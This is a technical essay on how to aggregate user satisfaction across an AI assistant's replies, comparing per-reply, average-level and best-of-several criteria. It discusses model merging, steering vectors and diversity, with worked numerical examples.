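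To alternate, an assistant only needs to know the turn number, since it can write tersely on odd turns and exhaustively on even ones. It needs memory of its earlier replies when it doesn't control the level of every reply. Suppose the first prompt of a two-reply session forces a reply at level 2 or level 8, with equal probability. An assistant that remembers the first reply can follow a 2 with an 8, or an 8 with a 2, and score 10. Without memory, its best second reply is at level 5, and its expected score is 7.75.

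Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that when only one trial counts, there are problems in which a policy that can change with time beats every policy that cannot, and a policy that uses the full history beats both. Mutti and colleagues had found the same advantage in small experiments. In one of them, an agent had to divide six steps as evenly as possible among three places. The best policy for a single trial remembered where it had been and always achieved an even split, whereas the best policy for infinitely many trials chose at random and sometimes produced an uneven one. Using the full history gets harder as it grows, however, because the number of possible histories increases exponentially with their length.

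### One user's average and the average over users

An assistant could also choose a style once per user and keep it for life. Half of its users would receive only replies at level 2, and the other half only at level 8. A company that monitored the average over all users would find a detail level of 5 every day, with a utility of 10. But each user's average would be 2 or 8, with a utility of 1.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a process *ergodic* if the average over many histories at one moment equals the long-run average along a single history. A style fixed for each user breaks this condition, so the E in u(E[r]) must be the average over the replies one user receives if the result is to describe that user's satisfaction.

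Averages over many runs can also mislead when one event affects everything that follows. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. Points add up across trips, but a destroyed robot earns nothing more. Over a single robot's lifetime, the direct route therefore has the higher expected total only for up to 22 trips, and the safe route is ahead from 23 trips on.

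### Utility over whole histories

Both criteria can be written as utility functions over a whole history h of N replies. The per-reply criterion adds up the scores of the replies:

U(h) = (u(r₁) + … + u(r_N)) / N.

The average-level criterion takes a function of the average:

U(h) = u((r₁ + … + r_N) / N).

An average-level user and a per-reply user can therefore both care about every reply in the history, but only for the average-level user can one reply compensate for another. Suppose a session has two replies and the first was at level 2. The average-level user does best with a second reply at level 8, which brings the average to 5. The per-reply user wants level 5, whatever came before. Compensation can be incomplete, since after three replies at level 2, even a reply at level 10 raises the average only to 4, for a score of 9.

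*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when preferences between histories can be expressed as a sum of rewards for single steps. It starts from preferences over lotteries, in which each possible history has some probability. Four standard axioms of rational choice guarantee that every history has a utility and that a lottery is worth the expected utility of its histories. A fifth axiom must hold for the utility to be a sum of rewards. Without discounting, this axiom requires that when two histories are equally likely, the person does not care which of them gets an extra step at the beginning.

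A terse reply at level 2 and an exhaustive one at level 8 show how the average-level criterion breaks this axiom. Take two histories, one consisting of a single terse reply and the other of a single exhaustive reply, and let the extra step be another terse reply. The person has two options:

- Put the extra reply before the terse one. The lottery is then between terse–terse and exhaustive.
- Put the extra reply before the exhaustive one. The lottery is then between terse–exhaustive and terse.

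Every reply in these histories is 3 levels from the favourite, so a user who adds up per-reply scores is indifferent between the options. An average-level user prefers the second option. Both histories in the first option have utility 1, while terse–exhaustive in the second averages 5 and has utility 10, which raises the expected utility to 5.5. Discounting does not help, because the axiom would then require the difference in utility between terse–terse and terse–exhaustive, which is 9, to be a multiple of the difference between terse and exhaustive, which is 0.

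Bowling and colleagues also show how to express the utility as a sum of rewards again. The reward for a step can be the utility of the history after it minus the utility before it. For the average-level user, an exhaustive reply after a terse one raises the utility from 1 to 10 and gets a reward of 9, while the same reply after another exhaustive one gets 0. Kim and colleagues train policies with rewards of this kind, and their method needs only the running totals of the attributes and the time elapsed. Someone who sees only a single prompt and reply cannot compute such a reward.

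Before an assistant picks one style for life, the user faces a lottery between an all-terse history and an all-exhaustive one, each with utility 1. *Independence*, one of the four standard axioms, implies that a lottery between two equally good histories is as good as either, so this lottery is also worth 1. Averaging the levels across both histories before applying utility would give 10, which contradicts the axiom. A user who accepts the axioms can therefore apply utility to the average level within the history that happens, but not to an average across possible histories.

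A designer could in principle use any function of the history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal, including arbitrary functions of whole histories. It considers such functions generally intractable to optimise, and finds no option that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Applying utility only to each reply or to the average over many replies restricts what a designer can express, but it makes the problem manageable.

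### What averages hide about the prompt

A reply's level of detail alone does not show whether it suited the prompt. Suppose a user asks a trivial question that needs 50 words, then asks for an essay that needs 950. Three assistants answer both, and their replies have the same average length.

| Assistant | Trivial question | Essay | Average length | Average error (too long counts as plus, too short as minus) | Average distance from the right length |
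|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the prompt | 50 | 950 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 450 |
| Reverses the lengths | 950 | 50 | 500 | 0 | 900 |

The average-level criterion cannot separate these assistants if the attribute is length. Scoring each reply by its length alone also fails to separate the first and third assistants, whatever the utility function, because they write replies of the same two lengths. A function that peaks at 500 words would even score the second assistant above the first.

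The designer could instead measure each error relative to the length the prompt needs. This helps only the per-reply criterion, which can penalise each error separately. Under the average-level criterion, an essay that is 900 words too short still cancels out an answer that is 900 words too long. Averaging the distance from the right length does distinguish the assistants, but that is the per-reply criterion again, as with the reward model that scores how well a level suits the user.

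A designer who wants to allow compensation can keep separate averages for different kinds of prompt. The first assistant then has the averages (50, 950) and the third has (950, 50). A long essay can still make up for a short one, but a long answer to a trivial question cannot. The utility functions that Santos, Sardinha and Melo study have this form, since they depend on how often each action occurs in each situation. The categories are hard to choose. If they are too broad, the averages hide mismatches, and if each prompt has its own category, there is nothing to average.

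### Three timescales in one problem

A user can care about single replies, sessions and years at the same time. One insulting reply may hurt immediately, a session of exhaustive replies may be tiring, and over a year, a habit of leaving out explanations may keep the user from learning. Mertens and colleagues compare the step criterion (RSR), the episode criterion (ESR) and the long-run criterion (SER) in a simulated workplace with toxic substances, where exposure can do harm on all three timescales.

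Three employees share three tasks, and a schedule assigns each employee to one task per day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and a more skilled employee absorbs less. The daily dose is

dose = (1 − skill) × toxicity + random noise,

with a minimum of zero. An S-shaped curve turns each employee's dose into a utility between 0 and 1, and the three utilities are added. The daily curve drops around a dose of 25, and the monthly curve drops around 400. The step criterion applies the daily curve to each day. The episode criterion applies the monthly curve to each month's total, and the long-run criterion applies the same curve to the expected monthly total. A fourth method multiplies the utilities from all three timescales.

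| Criterion | Schedule after training |
|---|---|
| Step (RSR) | Employees mostly stay on the tasks that suit their skill |
| Episode (ESR) | Employees switch tasks, and each receives a monthly dose near 400 |
| Long run (SER) | Employees 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400, while employee 3 receives much more |
| All three multiplied | Employees switch, but employee 3 mostly does the most toxic task |

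The doses explain why the step criterion and the monthly limit conflict. If all employees stay on the tasks that suit them, their daily doses, ignoring noise, are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below the daily limit of 25. But the first employee's dose adds up to 525 in a month, well above the monthly limit of 400. Switching tasks lowers that total but puts some days above the daily limit, because employees 2 and 3 receive doses of 28 and 56 on the most toxic task.

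The contrast between the episode and long-run results is less convincing. Without the noise, no schedule can keep all three employees below 400, since even the most equal division gives each of them about 406 a month. On the monthly curve, this division has a total utility of about 1.40. Giving employee 3 the most toxic task every day has a total utility of about 1.98, because the other two are safe and the curve is nearly flat at very high doses. A fixed schedule without noise produces the same totals every month, so its utility is the same under ESR and SER. The noise is too small to reverse the order. The balanced schedule is therefore not the best under ESR, and the experiment probably produced it partly because each criterion used a different training algorithm.

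Mertens and colleagues present the experiment, which covers one toy problem with three random seeds, as a proof of concept. Multiplying the three utilities is a heuristic that penalizes schedules that neglect a whole timescale, but it does not protect each employee, because every utility is a sum over employees. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the imaginary company needs more staff or better protection, which a manager who looked only at the episode result might have missed.

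They also mention a timescale between the monthly and the long-run criteria. Toxicologists treat exposure of up to about 90 days as a separate category, which would correspond to three runs of the monthly schedule, or n = 3 on the scale from one unit to infinitely many. Other problems mix the timescales differently. A company may want a low average serving time, but a few very long waits can damage its reputation. In radiation therapy, each session has to spare the surrounding organs, while the doses together have to kill the tumour.

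### Combining a concern for each reply with one for the long run

Kim and colleagues offer a more systematic way to combine two timescales. Their *Aggregation–Expectation–Transformation* (AET) formula, G(E[F(R)]), applies F before averaging and G after it.

Suppose an assistant can write replies with the following levels of detail and warmth: (9, 1), (7, 3), (4, 4), (3, 7) and (1, 9). The utility function is again the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers.

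- The average-level criterion is satisfied with any mixture that averages (5, 5). An even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is as good as an even mix of (7, 3) and (3, 7).
- The per-reply criterion favors (7, 3) and (3, 7), but it is indifferent between alternating them and always using the same one.
- For AET, let F subtract 2 from both levels of any reply in which either level is below 2, and let G add the logarithms of the resulting averages. The even mix of (7, 3) and (3, 7) still averages (5, 5), but the even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) drops to (3, 3). The best policy is now the even mix of (7, 3) and (3, 7), and no other policy ties with it.

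Kim and colleagues also define a family of objectives that moves gradually from ESR to SER. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how the nonlinearity is divided between F and G. Apart from constants, F raises each level to the power α. At α = 0 the objective is ESR with logarithmic utility, and at α = 1 it is SER. In their three-action problem, the choice was between always using (4, 4) and an even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9). After the transformation, the average for each attribute is 4^α for the moderate action and (9^α + 1)/2 for the mix. Both averages equal 2 at α = ½. The moderate action is best when α is below ½, and the mix is best when it is above. In their taxi simulation, one-sided episodes gradually became more common as α increased.

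F can also contain a safety requirement. In another experiment, a simulated two-legged robot earned utility for covering distance with little effort. With one setting of this trade-off, it walked in a crouch and fell in 21.3% of episodes. Kim and colleagues added a second utility that penalised episodes in which the robot did not stay upright long enough, and the rate of falls dropped to 1.7%. G only added the two expected utilities here, so the improvement came from the requirement on each episode, not from balancing long-run averages.

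AET allows nonlinear functions in only two places, but a designer can still cover three timescales, which are single replies, sessions and all sessions together. If the unit is a session, the designer can compute a penalty for each badly judged reply and add it as another attribute. F then applies to the session's totals, including the total penalty, and G applies to the averages over all sessions. The training method of Kim and colleagues can handle this objective if G is concave. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, so it can find good policies only for combinations of situation and running totals that appear in the recordings.

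## What weight-averaged steering does to individual replies

For a user who likes moderate detail, blending is better than mixing under the per-reply criterion, while the two are equally good under the average-level criterion. Alternating between a terse and an exhaustive policy clearly produces a mix. Weight-averaged steering is harder to classify because it produces one new model, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that each of the model's replies has an intermediate level of detail.

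### Three ways to combine two models

Suppose a designer takes two copies of a language model and trains one further to write terse replies and the other to write exhaustive ones. Each model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The designer can combine the two models in three ways, each with a setting λ between 0 (only the terse model) and 1 (only the exhaustive model).

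- Average the parameters. A model's parameters θ are the numbers that determine its computations. The designer replaces each pair of corresponding numbers with their weighted average, θ = (1 − λ)θ_T + λθ_E, and runs the single model that results.
- Combine the next-token scores. The designer runs both models on the same text and averages their scores, z = (1 − λ)z_T + λz_E. The system draws one token from the combined scores, adds it to the text and repeats the step.
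- Pick one model per reply. The system chooses the exhaustive model with probability λ and the terse model otherwise, and the chosen model writes the whole reply.

Picking one model per reply is mixing, and its effect on detail follows from the means m and variances V of the two models:

mean = (1 − λ)m_T + λm_E

variance = (1 − λ)V_T + λV_E + λ(1 − λ)(m_E − m_T)².

The last term comes from the distance between the two styles. With means of 1 and 9 and λ = ½, it equals 16, the variance of the alternating assistant.

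The effect of combining scores depends on how the text develops. As a simplified example, suppose the terse model stops after each sentence with probability 1/2 and the exhaustive model with probability 1/10. Their odds of stopping are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. Averaging the scores at λ = ½ gives the geometric mean of these odds, 1 to 3, so the combined system stops after each sentence with probability 1/4.

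| Method | Mean number of sentences | Standard deviation | Replies with one sentence | Replies with 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse model alone | 2 | 1.4 | 50% | almost none |
| Exhaustive model alone | 10 | 9.5 | 10% | 14% |
| Combined scores, λ = 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Combined scores, λ = 0.73 | 6 | 5.5 | 17% | 3% |
| One model per reply, λ = 0.5 | 6 | 7.9 | 30% | 7% |

The last two rows have the same mean, but combining the scores produces fewer very short and very long replies. It also makes the mean change nonlinearly with λ, so λ = ½ doesn't give the midpoint between the two models.

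Averaging parameters should have nearly the same effect as combining scores if the two models have stayed close to their common starting point θ₀. Near that point, the scores are approximately linear in the parameters:

z(θ) ≈ z(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀),

where J contains the slopes of the scores. Inserting the averaged parameters gives (1 − λ)z(θ_T) + λz(θ_E), which is the formula for combined scores. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, explain their results with an approximation of this kind. It can fail when training has moved the models far apart.

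### How combined scores can still produce a mix

In the length example, the system can stop after any sentence, and both models influence each decision. Other attributes depend heavily on the first few words. Suppose the terse model opens with a bare "Yes" in 90% of replies and with "There are several factors" in 10%, and the exhaustive model does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined scores give each opening a probability of 50%. If both models then continue in the style of the opening, half the replies are terse and half are exhaustive, even though the system combines the models at every token.

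Attributes that build up over many small choices, such as length, therefore probably tend to blend, while those that depend on one early choice, such as whether to refuse a request, probably tend to mix. The same model could blend some attributes and mix others.

A blend is not always desirable either. *MoD* (2024) criticises parameter averaging because it can give high probability to outputs that neither original model was likely to produce, and proposes mixing the models' output distributions instead. If one model writes programs in Python and the other in Java, an output between the two is useless. But if a per-reply user wants detail level 5 and the designer has models at levels 1 and 9, the designer needs an output that neither model was likely to produce.

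### Rewarded soups and personalized soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of weight-averaged steering in *Rewarded soups*. They start from one pre-trained model and train a separate copy for each reward model. They then average the copies' parameters with many sets of weights, test the resulting models on validation prompts and keep the one that scores highest on the user's own reward. With two rewards, two training runs yield a range of models, whereas the conventional method trains a new model for every linear weighting of the rewards.

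In one experiment, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7b to summarise news, with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. As λ moved from 0 to 1, the two mean rewards traced a *front*, a curve of trade-offs between them. Conventional training produced a front of much the same shape. The area between the curve and an ideal point (smaller is better) was slightly smaller for conventional training on news (0.340 against 0.367) and slightly smaller for the soups on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

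Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the idea to individual preferences. They trained models for six preferences in three opposing pairs: replies suited to an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, concise or very informative replies, and friendly or unfriendly replies. For each of the eight possible users, they averaged the parameters of three models, one from each pair. They never averaged the concise model with the very informative one, so their experiment does not test whether averaging opposites produces moderate replies.

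Jang and colleagues' evaluation is closer to the per-reply criterion than a front is. For each of 50 prompts, a judge compared replies from two methods on all three preferences, and a reply won if it was better on more preferences than it was worse on. The win rate is the share of wins, so the evaluation applies a nonlinear rule to each reply before averaging, although a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. With GPT-4 as the judge, personalized soups had the highest average win rate, 55.2%. With human judges, they came second at 55.3%, behind a single model trained on all eight combinations (58.7%).

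### Reading a reward front

Each point on a front gives the mean rewards over many replies, E[r], but a user whose utility applies to each reply needs the mean utility, E[u(r)]. A point at (5, 5) could come from replies that all score (5, 5) or from an even mix of replies that score (9, 1) and (1, 9). The front is sufficient only for users whose utility is a weighted sum of the rewards, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only these users.

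The shape of a front gives some information about single replies. If a coin toss that ignores the prompt decides which of two original models writes each reply, the average rewards always fall on the straight line between those of the two models. Rame and colleagues found fronts above that line, so their averaged models were not equivalent to a coin toss between the originals. In an experiment with image generators, some averaged models scored higher on one aesthetic reward than the model trained for that reward, which a coin toss between the originals could not achieve.

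Blending would put the front above the line if the rewards were concave in the attribute. Suppose one reward is −(detail − 1)² and the other is −(detail − 9)². Replies split evenly between levels 1 and 9 have mean rewards of (−32, −32), while replies that are all at level 5 have mean rewards of (−16, −16). If the rewards were linear in detail, the two sets of replies would have the same mean rewards.

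A front can also lie above the line because the model matches the style to the prompt, without blending styles in any reply. On an easy question, let a terse reply have rewards (8, 4) and an exhaustive one (2, 5). On a hard question, let them have (5, 2) and (4, 8). A model that answers the easy question tersely and the hard one exhaustively averages (6, 6), well above the line's midpoint of (4.75, 4.75), though every reply is at one of the two extremes. This could suit a per-reply user very well, but the designer cannot tell from the front whether the model is blending styles or matching them to prompts.

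### Later soups

The method's successors have mostly tried to raise the fronts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that a model trained for a single reward is a poor ingredient. In their example, a model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The best parameters are (1, 1) for the first reward and (3, −1) for the second, which average to (2, 0). But the best parameters for the average reward are (2, −0.6), because the second reward is more sensitive to y. Xie and colleagues therefore train each ingredient on a combination of rewards. When each ingredient uses 60% of one reward and 40% of the other, the averaged parameters are about (2, −0.58).

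This method could help a per-reply user because its ingredients are more alike than specialised models would be, though Xie and colleagues do not discuss this. If the ingredients write at levels 3 and 7 instead of 1 and 9, a merged model that writes each reply at one level or the other misses level 5 by 2 points instead of 4. However, ingredients that are too similar leave the designer little range to steer in. Xie and colleagues judge the merged models by a weighted sum of rewards, so their results do not distinguish the per-reply criterion from the average one.

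*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) lets the averaging weights vary with the prompt and the layer of the network. Compared with fixed weights, choosing the best weights for each prompt raised the weighted sum of rewards by up to 13.1% on a task that balances helpfulness and safety, and up to 24.7% on summaries. These figures are upper bounds, and part of the gain may be luck, because the procedure chose the weights after the scores were known.

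They also use Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores a model by its largest weighted shortfall. They apply it to each reward's mean over a dataset, so it is an average-level criterion. Suppose half the replies have helpfulness 1 and safety 0, the other half have the reverse, both weights are ½, and the target for each reward is 1. The averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the largest weighted shortfall is 0.25. For each individual reply, it is 0.5.

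In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to hack a computer network. The model set for helpfulness gave operational advice, and the model set for safety gave a bare refusal. The balanced model declined, noted that the activity is illegal and pointed to legitimate resources on network security. This blended reply is better than either extreme. An even mix of the two extreme models' replies would have given the operational advice half the time. But this is a single prompt, and the balanced model's averaging weights depended on the prompt.

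### Evidence from interpolated models

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) ran the most direct test of moving between opposite styles. For each of five attributes (simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humor), they trained two adapters (small sets of added parameters) for Llama2-7b, one for each extreme. They then averaged the two adapters with different weights and had each resulting model write three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts. A separate classifier estimated the probability that a text was, for example, formal, and the mean of these probabilities was the attribute score.

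The scores rose smoothly with the weight on the second adapter. The rise was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but levelled off near one or both ends for sentiment and humor. The text stayed fluent at intermediate weights. This is good evidence that a designer can control the mean.

A mean formality score does not show how individual texts vary. A mean of 0.5 could come from 3,000 texts that each score 0.5, or from 1,500 clearly formal texts and 1,500 clearly informal ones. Randomly mixing formal and informal texts would also produce a straight line in the mean score. A classifier's probability does not directly measure how formal a text is either, since a text can score 0.5 because it is moderately formal or because the classifier cannot determine whether it is formal.

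The individual scores would help to separate these cases. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), reached only if every text scores 0 or 1. At a mean of 0.5, a variance near 0.25 would indicate a mix and a variance near 0 would rule one out. Comparing the three continuations of each prompt would also help, because in an even random mix all three would have the same style for only a quarter of the prompts.

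Rofin and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They then steered the original model in two ways, by adding a multiple of the difference between the two copies' parameters and by adding the same multiple of the difference between their next-token scores. For multiples between 0 and 1, the two methods gave almost identical curves for mean sentiment. This is consistent with the linear approximation, but the methods could still differ in the spread of sentiment.

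They also tracked the probabilities of the next word after "The movie was" as they moved from the negative copy to the positive one. Positive words became steadily more probable and negative words less so. Both kinds of word therefore remain possible between the extremes, and a review that begins with praise will probably continue with it. This looks more like a mix of positive and negative reviews than a series of lukewarm ones, but the plot covers only one prompt and one word.

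*An Attribute Interpolation Method in Speech Synthesis by Model Merging* (2024) averages the parameters of two text-to-speech models with the stated goal of blending their speech, to create voices between two speakers or emotion of intermediate strength. Sound varies continuously, but a language model has to output one word or another.

A short search found no study of interpolated language models that reports how attribute levels vary across individual replies. It is therefore an open question whether averaging the weights of a terse model and an exhaustive one produces moderate replies, though the experiment would take few resources.

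### A single model can contain a mix

It may seem that one set of parameters must have one style. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a counterexample. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on equal numbers of transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. The questions carried one of two labels, A or B. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After training, the model began about half its replies as Alice and half as Bob, and then behaved like that character for the rest of the reply. In their notation, the model approximates

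π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x and the weights w add up to 1. This is the formula for picking one policy per reply, but a single model carries it out. Barzdukas and colleagues created the mix on purpose, by training on mixed transcripts, so their result proves that such models are possible, not that parameter averaging produces them.

Further training can change the weights without changing the characters. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled A made the model become Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. In the mathematical analysis of this result, the mean reward of a mix is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, so training shifts all the weight to the component with the highest reward. This suits a per-reply user, who never needs the mix, but training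 on a separate score for each reply can destroy a mix that an average-level user may need. In the same analysis, when several components tie for the highest reward and a worse one is present, training increases the lead of whichever tied component started out more common.

The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model draws its tokens, has a similar effect. At temperature 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it favors likely tokens more strongly. If a terse opening has probability 60% and an exhaustive one 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the terse opening. Barzdukas and colleagues noticed that sampling at temperature 0 magnified small imbalances in their model. A designer who tests a merged model at temperature 0 could see a consistent style for a prompt and miss a mix of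 styles that appears at the temperature users get.

### How to tell a blend from a mix

The basic test is to send the merged model the same prompt many times, measure the detail of each reply and compare the results with those of the two original models. The test uses a single prompt because a model that adapts its detail to the prompt will vary widely across prompts, even if it perfectly blends the original models' levels of detail on each one.

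To test whether a merged model acts like a mix of the original models, it is safer to pool replies from the original models in the right proportion and check whether the merged model's replies have the same distribution. Counting the peaks in a chart of the results is not enough, because a mix can have only one peak. If two models have bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation, an even mix of them has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

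*Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a different problem. When asked for the energy in a given weight of food, some language models gave answers between a value computed from the weight and a value that seemed to be memorized for the food. The models could have been combining the two values within each answer or switching between them from one answer to the next. The study compared the probabilities of the possible answers to each prompt with simulated switching. In the four models with this tendency, only 0.6% to 7.1% of prompts had at least 15% of the probability near the computed value and at least another 15% near a memorized one, so these models were mostly combining the values within each answer. The same analysis would work for the level of detail in replies from a merged model.

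### Activation steering

Mean scores can mislead in the same way when a designer steers a model by changing its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. To make a *steering vector*, the designer records activations for examples with and without some behaviour, then subtracts the average for the examples without it from the average for those with it. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely.

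In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. They compared seven ways of preparing the examples used to compute the steering vectors, and measured how far steering moved the model's scores on each question toward the answer that matched the behaviour. All seven methods had a positive effect on average, but 29% to 43% of questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the method. For individual sets of questions, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A shift in the wrong direction does not always change the model's answer, because the same answer may still be the more likely one.

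A similar error pattern in the level of detail could satisfy a user who cares about the average and harm one who cares about each reply. Suppose an assistant writes every reply at detail level 3, and the user wants level 5. Steering raises two thirds of the replies to level 7 and lowers the rest to level 1. The mean is now 5, but the average distance from level 5 has grown from 2 to about 2.7, so a user who cares about each reply was better off before steering.

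Whether steering moves a reply in the wrong direction also depends on the question. Steering therefore fails even a user who cares only about the average over many replies, if that user mostly asks the kinds of questions for which this happens.

Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual examples pointed in similar directions and when the activations with and without the behaviour were clearly separate. A designer can check both before using a vector. Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that covers much of the same work. Both works use the same model and the same 36 sets of questions, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

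### Scoring each request

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, use a measure that suits a per-reply user much better. They asked language models to rewrite texts with specified changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each attribute had a scale from 0 to 1. The error for a request was the straight-line distance between the attribute levels the user wanted and the levels of the rewritten text:

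error = √((z₁ − t₁)² + … + (z₄ − t₄)²),

where z is the level reached and t is the target. Minus this error is a utility function for a single reply.

Over 2,048 requests, Llama3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Much of the error came from side effects, such as making a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. The median error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. Newer models may do better, but the same method can be used to measure their errors.

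Chang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, directly on the error of each request, using only difficulty and formality. This reduced its mean error from 0.300 to 0.119. Generating 128 candidates with the untrained model and keeping the closest one reduced it only to 0.210. For a per-reply user with a known favourite level, training for that level may therefore be more effective than averaging two extreme models.

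### Choosing a setting for each kind of user

Mean scores are the right measurement for an average-level user if they come from prompts like that user's own. The designer can read λ off a curve like those in Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, and it makes no difference to this user whether the model blends or mixes. Picking one model per reply is even more predictable, because the mean moves in proportion to λ. Parameter averaging is better when the user wants more of every attribute and the front lies above the straight line.

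For a per-reply user, the designer should sample many replies at each λ, using the temperature at which the assistant will run, then apply the utility function to each reply and choose the λ with the highest average score. The selection step in rewarded soups already allows this if the user's reward is a nonlinear score for single replies. The comparison should include the original models, λ = 0 and λ = 1, because one of them is at least as good as the averaged model if that model only mixes the two.

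Under the session criterion, the designer has to test whole conversations, because a language model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. A terse first reply may therefore make later replies terse too. A merged model that varies its style freely between separate prompts could still keep one style for a whole session. If it did, longer sessions would not bring the average closer to the user's favourite level.

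## When varied replies help the user

For a per-reply user who always wants the same moderate level of detail, an assistant can do no better than to write every reply at that level. But users' needs often change, and if a user can also choose among several replies, variety can help a great deal. Variety can also help a user who has grown tired of something that recent replies had in common.

### Three kinds of diversity

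Researchers use the word diversity for at least three different things.

- *Content variety* is different content at the same attribute levels. Ten jokes on ten subjects, all equally long and equally warm, differ only in content.
- *Level variety* is a change in attribute levels from one reply to the next, which is the spread discussed above. An assistant that tells the same joke first in a sentence and then in a page has level variety but no content variety.
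- A *menu* is a set of candidate replies that the user sees at once and can choose from. The candidates can differ in content, in levels or in both.

Varying the content of replies does not change the per-reply score or the average-level score, because both depend only on attribute levels. But a user who asks for ten jokes and gets the same one ten times will still object, so a designer who cares about variety has to measure it separately. When the user is given a menu of candidates, the utility function applies to something different, because the user uses only one of them.

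### A user whose needs change

Suppose a user wants detail level 2 half the time and level 8 the other half, and the assistant cannot tell which from the prompt. The user's utility is 10 minus the squared difference between the reply's level and the level the user wants.

| What the user sees | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| One reply at level 5 | 1 |
| One reply at level 2 or 8, at random | −8 |
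| Two independent draws from levels 2 and 8 | 1 |
| Three independent draws from levels 2 and 8 | 5.5 |
| One reply at level 2 next to one at level 8 | 10 |

The middle reply is always 3 levels off, so it scores 10 − 9 = 1. A random extreme scores 10 when it is right and 10 − 36 = −26 when it is wrong, for an average of −8. A user who sees both extremes side by side can always pick the right one. With n independent draws, the probability that all of them are wrong is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

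10 − 36/2ⁿ.

Varied replies help this user because the user can choose between them. Choosing between replies at the two extremes gives the user 9 points more than the middle reply, whereas having the assistant pick one of them at random gives 9 points less.

Reading a second candidate takes time, but in this example the menu of two is still better than the middle reply if the extra reading lowers the user's utility by less than 9 points. The assistant could also ask which level the user wants, which achieves the same result if answering is easier than comparing two replies.

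The best menu depends on how the user's needs vary, and extreme candidates are useful only if those needs are extreme too. Suppose the user is equally likely to want any level between 2 and 8. A single reply at level 5 then scores 7. A menu with levels 2 and 8 also scores 7, so the second candidate adds nothing, but a menu with levels 3.5 and 6.5 scores 9.25.

### Best of several as a third criterion

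A user who picks the best of N candidates has the utility

E[max(u(r₁), …, u(r_N))].

This is the *expected maximum*. Unlike the per-reply and average-level criteria, it counts only the best candidate. If the user can recognise a bad candidate and it does no harm, its only drawback is the time spent reading it.

The function u has to reflect what the user wants on the particular occasion. If an automatic judge chooses the reply based only on the fact that both needs are equally common, it rates levels 2 and 8 at −8 each and level 5 at 1. Given replies at all three levels, it would pick the level 5 reply, and the user would lose the benefit of variety.

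Under the per-reply criterion, a mixture of two policies is never better than the better of the two. This is no longer true when the user can choose. If the assistant writes each candidate at level 2 with probability p and at level 8 otherwise, the expected maximum is

10 − 18(pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ).

An assistant that always writes at level 2, or always at level 8, scores −8 however many candidates it offers. One that writes at each level half the time scores 5.5 with three candidates.

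Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, model a user who looks at replies one after another. After each reply, the user asks for another with probability p, the user's patience. The score for k replies is

(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ,

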